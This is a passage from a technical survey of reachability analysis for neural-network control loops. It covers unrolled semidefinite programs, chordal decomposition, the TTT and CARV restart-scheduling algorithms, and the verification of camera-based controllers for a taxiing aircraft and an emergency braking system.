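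The size of the advantage also changed between versions. In an earlier conference paper, *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Everett, Habibi and How (2021) reported a tenfold gain in tightness in half the time. Part of the later speed-up came from replacing the linear-program solver with the formula for the maximum over a box, which cut the time for 16 cells from 3.3 to 0.27 seconds.

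All of these errors are large, since even an error of 34 means the box is about six times too wide in each dimension. Everett and colleagues describe the build-up of error over many steps as an open problem and suggest computing several steps at once as a remedy.

### Several steps in one matrix inequality

Reach-SDP's inequality can cover T steps if the vector z contains the neurons of every step. With a linear plant, each later state is a linear function of the initial state and the neurons so far, so the later states need no entries of their own. The inequality becomes

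M_in(P) + M_mid(Q(0)) + … + M_mid(Q(T−1)) + M_out(S) ⪯ 0

where M_mid now has a different form at each step, and M_out describes the state after step T. For 2 state variables and 10 neurons, the matrix has side 1 + 2 + 10T, which is 13 for one step, 53 for five and 303 for thirty. If the controller's commands have limits, as in Reach-SDP, clipping each command adds two neurons per step. With one command, the side is then 15 for one step and 63 for five.

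Solving time usually grows at least as fast as the cube of the matrix's side. If it grew exactly that fast, the five-step inequality would take about 68 times as long as a one-step inequality, and the one-step method solves only five of those. An experiment with deeper controllers gives a rough idea of the actual solving time. Everett and colleagues ran Reach-SDP on a controller with ten layers of five neurons, whose one-step matrix also has side 53 before clipping. It took more than 800 seconds, compared with 43 for the two-layer controller.

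A plant with nonlinear terms needs more entries and constraints. Everett and colleagues used a semidefinite relaxation for the cubic term of a Duffing oscillator, a spring whose stiffness changes as it stretches. Their bounds were valid but looser than those for linear plants.

Most products in a large matrix of this kind do not appear in the constraints, because each layer depends directly only on the one before it. The survey *Chordal and factor-width decompositions for scalable semidefinite and polynomial optimization* (2021) represents a network as a chain whose links are pairs of neighbouring layers.

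 The survey describes how a theorem about chordal graphs makes use of this structure.

The graph has one vertex for each row of the matrix and an edge wherever an entry may differ from zero. It is chordal if every cycle of four or more vertices has an edge between two vertices that are not neighbours on the cycle. A matrix with a chordal graph is negative semidefinite (⪯ 0) exactly when it is a sum of smaller negative semidefinite matrices, one for each maximal group of mutually connected vertices. Replacing the large condition with the small ones therefore loses no precision.

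The compact matrix of side 53 lacks the chain structure because it writes each state in terms of all earlier commands, which connects every step to those before it. Keeping the later states as entries of z and adding the plant equations as constraints restores the chain. For five steps, the side grows from 53 to 63, but the matrix splits into five blocks of side 15, each containing the state before a step, the ten neurons, the state after the step and the constant. If solve time grew exactly with the cube of the side, the five blocks would take about a ninth of the time of the compact matrix, and each further step would add one block.

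Neighbouring blocks overlap in the state between them. Let R(t) be the part of the matrix that the solver moves from one block to the next at step t. The first two blocks then read

M_in(P) + M_mid(Q(0)) + R(1) ⪯ 0

−R(1) + M_mid(Q(1)) + R(2) ⪯ 0

The single-step argument also shows that every reachable state x(1) satisfies the quadratic inequality given by R(1), and that every reachable x(2) satisfies the one given by R(2). The unrolled semidefinite program thus passes one quadratic inequality from each step to the next, as the unrolled linear program does with a linear one.

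Xue, Lindemann and Alur (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification*, applied the decomposition to DeepSDP, the single-network method on which Reach-SDP builds. Their test case is the closest published example of a semidefinite program over many time steps. They trained networks to imitate one step of a cart-pole system and chained up to 30 copies, with no separate controller. The larger network has four layers of 40 neurons, so 30 steps give a matrix of side 4,805. Their decomposition produces blocks of side at most 121, and a second round splits most of these into pieces of side 81 and 41. They proved that the first round loses no precision and conjecture the same for the second, which showed no loss in their experiments.

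Without decomposition, three steps of the larger network sometimes exhausted a server's 692 GB of memory, while the double decomposition handled all 30 steps. But part of that advantage came from the software. When Xue and colleagues converted the undecomposed program to its dual form before solving it, it often ran more than ten times faster. This dual version was then faster than the single decomposition in nearly all the long runs, and faster than the double decomposition on sufficiently shallow networks. The double decomposition still scaled best with the number of steps, but wide layers remain a problem because its blocks grow with layer width.

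Xue and colleagues called the resulting boxes for the first eight steps reasonably good but did not compare them with one-step boxes, so their experiments do not show how much precision unrolling gained. I know of no semidefinite program from 2025 or 2026 that spans several steps of a closed loop. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) uses related techniques to prove that a loop is stable, which does not require sets for individual steps. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) alternates at every control interval between bounding the controller with CROWN and bounding the plant with Taylor models, which are polynomials with an error interval.

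### Constraints that link different steps

A large matrix also has room for constraints between neurons of different steps, which no one-step program can express. Hu and colleagues already use one for pairs of neurons within a step. The slope of a ReLU is never below 0 or above 1, so any two ReLUs with inputs x1 and x2 and outputs y1 and y2 satisfy

(y2 − y1)² ≤ (y2 − y1)(x2 − x1)

The inequality holds just as well if the two neurons belong to different steps.

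The object on the line shows what this can add. Its first two pushes, a0 and a1, are always equal because p1 = p0. But an unrolled linear program with triangles only bounds a1 − a0 by 1/2, since at p0 = 0 the triangles allow a0 = 0 and a1 = 1/2.

An unrolled semidefinite program with constraints on single neurons gives the same answer. It only requires the quadratic constraints to hold on average over some random mixture of values. In one permitted mixture, p0 is −1 or 1 with equal probability, a1 takes its correct value, and a0 is always 0. The averages of a0² and a0·p0 are then both zero, so the constraint on a0 holds, and a1 − a0 is 1/2 on average. The slope constraint excludes this mixture. Its right-hand side is zero because p1 = p0, so a1 must equal a0 and the bound falls to zero.

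Linking constraints can therefore give tighter bounds than unrolling alone, but the gain depends on which quantity is being bounded. For the position at step 3, the triangle relaxations were already exact.

Unrolling a semidefinite program can also lose precision. Take the two steps x1 = max(x0, 0) and x2 = max(−x1, 0), with x0 between −1 and 1. The true value of x2 is always 0. The unrolled program allows an equal mixture of two cases, one where x0 and x1 are both −1 and one where they are both 1. This mixture satisfies the constraints on x1 on average. Since x2 is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, the bound on x2 is 1/2. Adding the slope constraint between the two neurons does not help, because the mixture satisfies it too.

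A restart after the first step gives the box [0, 1] for x1. Reach-SDP describes a box by products of its inequalities, here x1(1 − x1) ≥ 0. This product is −1 on average in the mixture above, so the restart excludes the mixture, and the bound on x2 drops to 1/8. The theorem of Chen and colleagues does not cover this case, because its proof relies on every intermediate state of the unrolled program lying in the restart's box, and here x1 lies in the box on average but violates the product inequality.

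The remedy is to add the preliminary range of every neuron to the unrolled program as a quadratic constraint. Xue and colleagues do this with ranges from linear bound propagation. In one of their experiments, the program had no solution without the ranges because the general ReLU constraints were too weak.

Constraints between distant steps break the chain structure that keeps the blocks small. Five steps of ten neurons contain 1,225 pairs of neurons, 1,000 of which link different steps, and constraining every pair would fill in the matrix. Linking only neighbouring steps would be a compromise, with four overlapping blocks of side 27 instead of five of side 15. Hu and colleagues bound one step at a time, and Xue and colleagues constrain only single neurons and neighbouring layers. Neither group measured how much constraints between steps improve the bounds for a trained controller.

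## Choosing automatically when to restart

Where an analysis restarts affects how tight its sets are and how long they take to compute. Sidrane and colleagues chose OVERT's restarts from trial runs on each plant. Rober and colleagues faced the same choice when computing sets backwards in time. For plants with smooth nonlinearities, they propose computing a given number of one-step sets, then one set from an unrolled query, and repeating the pattern.

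Two algorithms from 2024 choose when to restart as they run. TTT chooses restarts to fit a time budget. CARV (Constraint-Aware Refinement for Verification) uses the safety property to find which steps need an unrolled query.

### The longest query a budget allows

TTT takes as input the number of steps n and a time budget in seconds. It can use any method that bounds unrolled queries, and Sidrane and Tumova use OVERT's mixed-integer programs.

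TTT begins with a search phase, in which it bounds each step k with a k-step query from the initial set and keeps the resulting boxes. The early sets are therefore about as tight as the method can make them, which also helps tighten the later ones.

After each query, TTT checks whether it has time for a longer one. It divides the query's running time by its number of steps and uses the largest such value so far, t, as its estimate of the time per step. If the last query covered k steps, TTT estimates that the next one will take (k + 1)·t and that covering the remaining n − k − 1 steps will take (n − k − 1)·t, for a total of n·t. It continues the search as long as n·t is less than the time left in the budget.

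When the search ends, TTT enters the jump phase. It covers the remaining steps with shorter unrolled queries, restarts after each one, and fills the gaps with one-step sets. Suppose there are 25 steps and the search reached step 7. TTT divides the remaining 18 steps by 7 and rounds up to get three jumps, so each jump is 6 steps long and they end at steps 13, 19 and 25. Jumps of 7 steps would leave a last jump of only 4, which Sidrane and Tumova want to avoid because it could make the final set loose.

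With an unlimited budget, the search continues to step n, and every set comes from a query that starts at the initial set. The theorem of Chen and colleagues implies that no schedule with restarts can then give tighter sets, as long as the method is separable and the constraints stay the same.

### When the time estimate fails

The solving time of a mixed-integer program can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so assuming a constant time per step can give a very inaccurate estimate. Suppose a one-step query takes 1 second and every further step triples the time, so that queries of 2 to 7 steps take 3, 9, 27, 81, 243 and 729 seconds. The horizon is 25 steps and the time limit is 1,400 seconds. After the six-step query, TTT has used 364 seconds and has 1,036 left. It estimates 40.5 seconds per step, or 1,013 seconds for the remaining work, so it continues to seven steps.

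The estimate for the seven-step query is 284 seconds, but the query takes 729. TTT then stops searching and makes three jumps of six steps. If each jump takes as long as the six-step query from the initial set, the three add another 729 seconds and bring the total to 1,822 seconds, 30% over budget. The jumps may take even longer because they start from larger boxes, over which more neurons can be unstable.

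The estimate can also end the search too soon. If each further step only doubles the time and the budget is 600 seconds, the search ends after eight steps and the whole run takes about 335 seconds. TTT does not use the remaining time to resume the search.

To reduce overruns, TTT gives the solver a time limit, which Sidrane and Tumova tuned by hand. If a search query reaches the limit, TTT switches to jumps and sizes them as if the search had ended one step earlier. For example, if a five-step query is interrupted in a 25-step problem, TTT covers the remaining 20 steps with five jumps of 4 instead of four jumps of 5. If a jump reaches the limit, TTT shortens the next jumps by one step.

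An interrupted query still gives a sound box, because OVERT takes the edges from the solver's dual bounds. But the box may be loose, since TTT accepts it as soon as the gap between the best solution and the dual bound is below 50%. If the gap is still larger when time runs out, TTT lets the solver continue, so it can still exceed the budget.

Sidrane and Tumova found that the error generally falls as the budget grows, though not at every increase. The jump rule is one reason a larger budget can increase the error. Over 25 steps, if the search reaches step 12, TTT covers the remaining 13 steps with jumps to steps 19 and 25, so there are at most six one-step sets in a row. If a larger budget lets the search reach step 13, TTT covers the remaining 12 steps with a single jump, so steps 14 to 24 are eleven one-step sets in a row. The set at step 25 may then be tighter, but several sets before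 it may be much looser.

Interrupted queries can have the same effect. With a larger budget, TTT may try an eight-step query that the solver cannot finish. All the jumps then start from that query's loose box, whereas with the smaller budget they would have started from a tight box at step 7.

### TTT against hand-tuned schedules

Sidrane and Tumova ran TTT with several budgets on four of the OVERT problems, using a notebook computer. They compared it with one-step boxes and with OVERT's hand-tuned schedules. The error is again the size of the computed sets relative to boxes around a million simulated states. Because samples can miss the extremes, the ratios slightly overstate the true error. For the two car problems, whose horizon is ten steps, the results were:

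| Problem | Method | Volume error | Width error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | One-step boxes | 37.7 | 1.88 | 10.3 s |
| C1 | Hand-tuned restarts | 4.90 | 1.31 | 400 s |
| C1 | TTT | 3.89 | 1.28 | 117 s |
| C2 | One-step boxes | 37.9 | 1.85 | 11.1 s |
| C2 | Hand-tuned restarts | 5.29 | 1.30 | 378 s |
| C2 | TTT | 4.43 | 1.29 | 131 s |

TTT took 71% less time than the hand-tuned schedule on C1 and 65% less on C2. It was also slightly more precise, as measured by width error.

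The savings may come from avoiding long queries. The hand-tuned schedule for the car uses two queries of five steps each. If TTT's search ended after four steps, two queries of three steps would cover the rest, and they would take much less time than the five-step queries if solving time grows quickly with length. This run would also have tight sets for steps 1 to 4, where the hand-tuned schedule has one-step boxes, which could explain the lower total error.

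On the pendulum problem S1, TTT was 21% faster than the hand-tuned schedule and had a smaller error by both measures. When allowed more time than the hand-tuned schedule took, it reduced the error by 40%. On the TORA problem T1, it was 24% faster with nearly the same error (1.5% lower by width and 1.2% higher by volume).

Sidrane and Tumova report time savings of 20 to 70% for a similar error. But for each problem, they tried a series of budgets and picked a run that matched or nearly matched the hand-tuned error in less time. Someone with a new plant has to choose one budget beforehand, without knowing whether a slightly different one would do better. On the other hand, TTT's times include the search for a good query length, but the hand-tuned times don't.

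TTT can also be combined with splitting the initial set, because it only determines how the steps are divided. The experiments did not test this combination.

### Refining only where a set touches an unsafe state

A loose set does no harm unless it overlaps the unsafe region, so Rober and How's CARV computes one-step sets by default and checks each one against the safety constraint. If the set at step t overlaps the unsafe region, CARV tries to replace it with a tighter one from an unrolled query. The user sets k_max, the maximum length of such a query.

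CARV searches the earlier sets for a good starting point for the query. It goes back from step t, and whenever it finds a set that came from an unrolled query, it bounds step t again from that set. If the new set does not touch the unsafe region, CARV continues with one-step sets from the new set. If not, it looks further back.

If CARV has gone back k_max steps without success, it builds a chain of unrolled queries from the initial set. On the ground robot, the one-step sets avoided both obstacles until step 35, when they touched the second one. With k_max = 10, CARV traces back from step 35 to steps 25, 15 and 5, and then to the initial set. It then runs a five-step query to step 5 and ten-step queries to steps 15, 25 and 35. If the last set still touches the obstacle, CARV stops without a proof.

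A uniform schedule with intervals of 10 would compute tight sets only at steps 10, 20, 30 and so on, so step 35 would get a one-step set. CARV's chain instead always ends at the step that caused the problem. Each query contains at most k_max copies of the loop, which also limits its memory use.

Once the chain exists, later repairs often take little computation. For example, if the one-step set at step 37 overlaps the obstacle, CARV first tries a two-step query from the tight set at step 35.

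### CARV's time and memory

Rober and How used CROWN for all bounds and compared CARV with one-step sets on a partitioned initial set, fully unrolled queries, and restarts at regular intervals. In their double integrator, position must stay above 0 and velocity above −1 for 30 steps. Rober's thesis proposal, *Practical Techniques for Reachability-Based Safety Verification of Real-World Neural Feedback Loops* (2025), added a nonlinear quadrotor with six state variables.

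| Method | Double integrator | Ground robot | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step sets, partitioned initial set | 20.79 s, proved | 540.10 s, proved | not proved |
| Fully unrolled queries | 29.42 s, proved | out of memory | not proved |
| Restarts at regular intervals | 1.77 s, not proved | 9.71 s, not proved | 35.41 s, not proved |
| CARV | 3.11 s, proved | 9.32 s, proved | 32.48 s, proved |

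For the ground robot, the partition's 648 cells required 33,696 one-step computations over 52 steps. These took almost 60 times as long as CARV and used all 32 GB of the machine's memory, 40 times as much as CARV. The time excludes the trial and error Rober and How used to find the partition. They estimate that, with enough memory, the fully unrolled queries would have taken 864 seconds for all 52 steps.

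On the ground robot, CARV took about as long as restarts at regular intervals, between 9 and 10 seconds, because the conflict at step 35 made it refine sets all the way back to the start. But the regular schedule worked only with intervals of 8 steps, while CARV succeeded with every k_max that Rober and How tried from 8 to 24 and failed only with 6 and 7. CARV took longest when it failed, because it refined as many sets as it could before stopping.

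Rober and How suspect that if CARV works for one k_max, it works for every larger value, but they have not proved this. Chen and colleagues' theorem does not settle the question, because a larger k_max can move restarts as well as remove them. For a conflict at step 35, the restarts are at steps 5, 15 and 25 with k_max = 10, and at steps 11 and 23 with k_max = 12.

CARV also tolerated larger obstacles than the regular schedule, which failed as soon as Rober and How enlarged the obstacles' radii slightly. Partitioning worked up to an increase of 0.11, CARV with k_max = 10 up to 0.20, and CARV with k_max = 24 up to 0.29. No method that represents sets as boxes could succeed beyond 0.33. CARV also took less time when the obstacles were smaller, since fewer of its sets needed refinement, while partitioning always used the same 648 cells.

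### A time budget or a safety property

The example of the object on the line shows how CARV and TTT differ. Suppose again that positions below −2.5 are unsafe. CARV's one-step sets pass the check at steps 1 and 2 but not at step 3, so CARV runs a three-step query, which completes the proof. If TTT's budget only allows a search up to step 2, TTT restarts there and gets the lower bound of −3, which is too loose to prove safety.

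CARV's k_max can cause the same failure. With k_max = 2, CARV would restart at step 1, where the box still allows position −1 together with velocity −1. The lower bound on the position at step 3 would again be −3.

If only positions below −5 were unsafe, three one-step sets would be enough for CARV, but TTT would still spend time computing tighter sets than the proof needs. Rober makes the general criticism that TTT does not take into account how its sets relate to the safety constraints, so it may tighten them where this does not help the proof.

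TTT's sets are more useful when the property is not yet known or there are several to check, because TTT does not tailor them to any one constraint. CARV tightens its sets only where a particular constraint requires it, so a new constraint may need a new run. If CARV fails, it stops at the step it could not repair and computes no sets beyond it.

The choice of when to restart also depends on the solver. With TTT's mixed-integer programs, one extra step can multiply the running time, so the main concern is keeping queries short. The running time of CROWN queries grows more slowly, and the ones CARV uses are short enough that it can run several whenever a set fails the check. The same procedure could be slow with mixed-integer programs, because one conflict can trigger a chain of queries.

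Rober and How compared CARV with regular restarts but not with TTT. They suggest combining CARV with TTT by letting TTT's budget rule choose k_max. The property would then determine where to place the unrolled queries, and the budget would limit their length.

### Later tools that save unrolling for hard cases

CLIPPER, by Akinwande and colleagues, follows a policy similar to CARV's. It uses one-step reachability by default and unrolled analysis only to tighten the sets at which a check fails. When it splits the states at some step into cells during its branch-and-bound search, it also restarts its one-step pass from each cell.

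In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) apply the idea to parts of the initial set instead of individual steps. They divide the initial states of an emergency braking system into 10,000 cells. For each cell, they first look for a failing trajectory by simulation. If they find none, they try one-step bounds, then tighter relaxations and splitting, then unrolled queries, and finally a backward analysis from the unsafe states. Each method handles only the cells that the earlier ones could not decide.

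The unrolled queries contributed almost nothing in this procedure. On the grayscale version of the benchmark, one-step bounds with their refinements proved 2,759 cells safe, unrolled queries proved 3, and backward analysis proved 3,774. On the colour version, which Akinwande and colleagues had not finished analysing, backward analysis had proved 4,216 cells safe and the unrolled queries had not yet decided any. Akinwande and colleagues do not know why the unrolled queries contributed so little.

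Time limits may partly explain the results on the colour version, where unrolled queries had 120 seconds per cell, compared with an hour on the grayscale version. They are less likely to explain the grayscale results. An earlier method that also unrolls the loop had proved 2,669 of the grayscale cells safe, and in the new procedure backward analysis decided all of them. All stages together took under 10 hours of computing time for these cells, an average of less than 14 seconds each, so the unrolled queries cannot have used much of their one-hour limit. This suggests that unrolling could have decided these cells, but that the particular unrolled analysis was too loose or ended early.

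## Unrolling controllers that take images as input

The 10,000 braking cells that Akinwande and colleagues analysed come from *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024; published at AAAI 2025). In most of the loops discussed so far, the controller receives the state as a short list of numbers. The braking controller receives a camera image instead, so a proof needs a description of every image the camera could produce in a given state.

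Nobody can write the set of all images of a car 5 metres ahead as constraints on pixel values, because those images depend on the car's shape, the weather and whatever else is on the road. Geometric camera models can compute the image of a simple scene, but Cai and colleagues point out that these models do not apply to complex scenes.

### A generator in place of the camera

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) replaced the camera with a neural network that generates images. Their example is a small aircraft that steers itself along a runway using a camera on its wing. The state is the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ, the angle between its direction and the line.

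Katz and colleagues trained a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN), in which a generator draws an image from the state and a few random numbers called latent variables, while a discriminator learns to tell these images from the training images. The latent variables account for variation that the state does not determine, such as how much of a painted dash is in view. The training data were 10,000 runway images from a flight simulator, reduced to 8 × 16 grey pixels. Most verifiers of the time required plain ReLU networks, so they trained a small one, with four hidden layers of 256 units, to reproduce the generator's images.

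Feeding the generator's output into the controller gives a single network whose four inputs are p, θ and two latent variables. Methods for state-based controllers can analyse this network if they allow every value of the latent variables. Analysts choose the range of those values, and Katz and colleagues cut it from ±1 to ±0.8 because the generator produced odd artefacts near the edges of the range.

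Any proof obtained this way applies only to the loop with the generator in it. To judge how well the generator covers the real images, Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find, for each training image, the closest image the generator can produce for the same state. This showed that one generator never produced parts of the centre-line dashes. But the training images all came from one 200-metre stretch of runway, so the test does not cover images from elsewhere.

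Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, give conditions under which a proof about generated images also covers the real camera. For every state and environment, some setting of the latent variables must give an image within a distance ε of the real one, and the proof must cover all images within ε of the generated ones. They expect the first condition to hold if the generator is rich enough and has enough training data, but this does not establish any particular value of ε. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the validity of generative stand-ins an open question. It relies instead on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns measured errors into bounds that hold with a stated probability.

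### One-step error and multi-step error

The aircraft moves at v = 5 m/s and has a distance of L = 5 m between its front and back wheels. Every Δt = 0.05 seconds its state changes by

p' = p + vΔt·sin θ

θ' = θ + (v/L)Δt·tan φ

The network estimates p and θ from the image. Once per second, the controller uses these estimates to update the steering angle, φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

Katz and colleagues divide the state space into 128 × 128 cells. For each cell, a verifier finds the smallest and largest steering angle over all states in the cell and all latent variables. The sine and tangent increase over the relevant range, so putting the largest values into the update gives the largest next state, and putting in the smallest values gives the smallest. The method marks every cell that touches the resulting box as reachable, then repeats the process from those cells. Cai and colleagues use this method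 as their baseline and attribute its loose bounds to two errors.

The one-step error arises because the baseline computes the range of the steering angle separately from the state. Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line with a heading error θ between −1° and 1°, and the network's estimates are perfect. The steering angle is then −0.44θ, and after one second the heading error is about θ − 0.44θ = 0.56θ, so the true range is [−0.56°, 0.56°]. The baseline combines the largest heading error, 1°, with the largest steering angle, 0.44°, although the aircraft never steers right while pointing right. Its range is therefore [−1.44°, 1.44°], which is 44% wider than the initial range when it should be 44% narrower. Reach-LP avoids this mistake by bounding the command with functions of the state.

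The multi-step error comes from expanding the box to whole grid cells. If the box overlaps a cell by a millimetre, the next step starts from the whole cell. This concretizes to a union of cells instead of one box, but the excess builds up in the same way.

### Composing one step and chaining several

To remove the one-step error, Cai and colleagues put the generator, the controller and the plant into one query that bounds the next state directly, so the terms in θ in the example can cancel. They tried two ways of doing this.

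One approach is to append the plant's update to the network as an extra layer and pass everything to α-β-CROWN, the successor of CROWN. This failed for the taxiing aircraft. α-β-CROWN supports the tangent, but its initial bounds on intermediate values can be very loose. The real steering angle stays well within ±90°, but if the computed bounds reach past those limits, the tangent has no finite bound and the analysis fails before any refinement can help. Using the baseline's tight range for the steering angle as the initial bounds might have avoided the problem, but Cai and colleagues switched to another method.

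That method uses star sets, each consisting of a centre plus weighted sums of fixed vectors, with linear constraints on the weights. The verifier nnenum splits the set of inputs wherever a ReLU changes branch. The network is linear on each piece, so nnenum can write both the state and the command in terms of the same weights, which preserves the relation between them. For the plant, Cai and colleagues replace the sine and tangent with straight lines and add an interval for the largest possible deviation. No infinite values appear, because the range of the steering angle is exact by this point. Because nnenum has to enumerate the pieces, the network must be of moderate size and contain only ReLUs.

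Unrolling reduces the multi-step error. Cai and colleagues chain m copies of the composed step and snap to the grid only after the last one. Each copy has its own latent variables because the environment may change between steps, so a two-step query for the aircraft has six inputs. The proof therefore also covers abrupt changes in the surroundings between images, which is safe but probably stricter than necessary.

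An m-step query does not bound the states at the steps in between. With m = 2, the aircraft could be off the runway at step 1 and back on it at step 2. From the cells at step k, the algorithm therefore runs queries of every length from 1 to m, which give the sets at steps k + 1 to k + m. Only the last set starts the next round. OVERT covers the intermediate steps with a chain of one-step boxes that become progressively looser, whereas here each set in a round is computed directly from the round's starting cells. This requires more copies of the loop. With m = 3, a round needs six copies per cell instead of three.

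The iteration ends when the set at step k + m consists of the same cells as the set at step k. Further steps would only repeat the same sets, so the cells found so far form an invariant set that contains every state the loop can ever reach. The sets may never repeat, so the algorithm also stops after a maximum number of steps.

A second algorithm works backwards from the unsafe cells. It marks them and all cells that can reach them in fewer than m steps, then repeatedly marks every cell that has a marked cell among its m-step successors. Cells still unmarked at the end are safe for all time.

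### Aircraft taxiing

The generator and controller for the aircraft form a network of eight fully connected layers. Cai and colleagues kept the 128 × 128 grid, with distances up to 11 m and heading errors up to 30°. They started the aircraft within 10 m of the centre line with a heading error of at most 10°. All three methods proved that it ends up near the centre line and stays there.

| Method | Cells after two steps, from one cell | Cells in the invariant set | Reached after | Machine time |
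|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55 | 661 | 22 s | not reported |
| Star sets, one step | 40 | 383 | 22 s | 51 h |
| Star sets, two steps | 25 | 240 | 26 s | 3,955 h |

The baseline's set is 175% larger than the set from two-step queries. Composition and unrolling contributed about equally to the difference. Composition cut the number of cells by 42%, and unrolling cut the remaining cells by 37%. But adding the second step multiplied the computing time by 77, to about 165 machine-days, and Cai and colleagues did not try a third. The times are rough because they are sums over machines with different hardware.

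The tighter sets did not change the verification result here, but they did in two harder variants. When Cai and colleagues doubled the width and height of the cells and started the aircraft within 9 m of the centre line, the baseline and the one-step method could no longer prove that it stays on the runway, while the two-step method could. With a controller that was trained for fewer episodes and converges more slowly, both star-set methods could prove this and the baseline could not.

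### Emergency braking

In the braking system, a car approaches a stopped vehicle and must stop before the distance d between them reaches zero. The state consists of d, up to 60 m, and the car's speed, up to 30 m/s, and the state space is divided into a grid of 100 × 100 cells. Twenty times per second, the controller estimates d from an image and computes the braking force from this estimate and the true speed. The generator has four latent variables, each within ±0.01.

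The convolutional version of the networks generates grey images of 32 × 32 pixels, and its generator and controller have eight convolutional layers in total. The transformer version generates colour images with 24 times as many values as the runway images. It has 22 convolutional layers and two self-attention layers, in which every part of an image can influence every other part.

These networks are too large for star sets, and not all of their activation functions are ReLUs. Because the plant is linear, α-β-CROWN can treat it as a network layer. For each cell, Cai and colleagues run simulations to find the smallest range of cells that contains the simulated next states. They then use the verifier to try to prove that every next state falls in this range, and widen the range until the proof succeeds.

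They also ran 5,000 simulations from each cell. A cell is unsafe if any of its simulations ends in a crash, and the remaining cells are candidates for a proof.

| Network | Control rate | Cells with a crash | Proved, 1 step | Proved, 2 steps | Proved, 3 steps | Undecided after 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 20 Hz | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| Convolutional | 10 Hz | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
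| Convolutional | 5 Hz | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |
| Transformer | 10 Hz | 3,517 | 390 | 2,890 | 5,707 | 776 |

(The paper's appendix swaps the 5 Hz and 20 Hz rows; the table follows the main text.)

At 20 Hz, one-step queries could not prove any cell safe, even for a car almost 60 m away and barely moving. Each grid cell is 0.6 m long and 0.3 m/s high, and a car in the slowest row moves at most 1.5 cm per step. That is enough to reach the next cell, and the next step then starts from all of that cell, including its far edge. In the analysis, the car therefore advances a whole cell every 0.05 seconds, as if it were driving at 12 m/s, until it hits the obstacle. Every braking car passes through the lowest speeds before it stops, so this problem affects every cell.

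This pattern already fails over two steps. According to the constants that Akinwande and colleagues read from the released model, the car slows by 2.53 m/s every second without braking and by up to 5.40 m/s more at full braking force. From 0.3 m/s, it needs about 64% of full force to stop within one step but only about 9% to stop within two.

In the table, the number of proved cells seems to depend mostly on the time between two snaps, however many steps it contains. At 0.1 seconds, two steps at 20 Hz prove 384 cells and one step at 10 Hz proves 390. At 0.2 seconds, two steps at 10 Hz prove 2,892 and one step at 5 Hz proves 2,859. Lowering the control rate proves about as many cells as unrolling and takes much less computation, but it makes the controller slightly worse, and the proof applies only to the slower loop.

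At 5 Hz, the second step added 3,024 cells and the third only 152, so there was little to gain from unrolling further. At 20 Hz, the third step was still very useful, but more steps were impractical because α-β-CROWN took too long on the larger network. At 10 Hz, the machine time for the convolutional network was 125 hours for one step, 169 for two and 374 for three. For the transformer version, it was 2,631, 3,113 and 3,609 hours. Cai and colleagues expect the time to grow exponentially with the number of state variables, because the size of the grid does.

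The abstract says the baseline cannot prove any state safe in a system with 24 times as many image values. Cai and colleagues infer this from the one-step result at 20 Hz, because the baseline is looser than their one-step method. But that result is for the convolutional network. The transformer network has 24 times as many values, and one-step queries proved 390 cells safe there at 10 Hz. The paper reports no run of the baseline on that network.

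### Later work on the same loops

Akinwande and colleagues have since determined whether each of the 10,000 cells is safe for the convolutional version at 20 Hz, using 1,043 GPU-hours. All but one of the 3,868 cells that Cai and colleagues left open are safe, so their analysis was too loose to settle almost all of those cells.

Some of this progress came from giving up the grid after the first step. Akinwande and colleagues start from the same cells but follow each one with its own boxes, which they never snap to the grid, for up to 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds. That is just long enough for a car at 30 m/s to roll to a stop without braking. Forward analysis with these one-step boxes proved 2,208 cells, compared with none for one-step queries on the grid. So most of the error that Cai and colleagues removed by unrolling at 20 Hz probably came from snapping. One advantage of the grid is that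 it yields invariant sets that hold for all time.

Akinwande and colleagues also replaced the generator that stands in for the colour camera. Theirs has about 29,000 parameters instead of 3.86 million, and its one latent variable is the altitude of the sun, so a proof covers an interpretable range of lighting conditions. It reproduced simulated camera images more faithfully than the generator of Cai and colleagues, whose verification problem did not fit into the memory of one H100 graphics processor. With the new generator, Akinwande and colleagues decided over 80% of the cells at 20 Hz, but only after replacing the attention layers in the network that estimates distance. In a test with 10 GPU-hours per network, they proved 120 cells with a convolutional network and 10 with the original attention network, but the attention network estimated distances more than twice as accurately.

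Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, removed the latent variables, so their generator produces exactly one image per state. On four simulated systems, this made the computed range for how clearly the loop meets or misses its property 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a cGAN. But such a generator cannot represent changes in lighting or weather, so the proof covers fewer conditions.

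Geng and colleagues also found that, on average, 67% to 78% of the remaining looseness came from bounding the generator and controller, and the rest from the plant. The networks' share grew with the size of the starting set. Like Katz and colleagues, they bounded one step at a time and computed the range of the command separately from the state. Composition and unrolling might therefore tighten their sets further, but they tested neither.

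The taxiing aircraft has also led to a harder version of the problem, in which the controller acts continuously. Unrolling can't handle this version because any stretch of time would contain infinitely many steps. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues instead replace the combined generator and controller in each cell with a linear function, plus an interval that bounds the difference between the two. Standard tools for differential equations can then bound the aircraft's motion. The proof is valid only if the network stays within those intervals, which existing verifiers had difficulty checking. ArjomandBigdeli and Bak turned this check into a benchmark, which *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes.

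## Branch and bound over the whole unrolled graph

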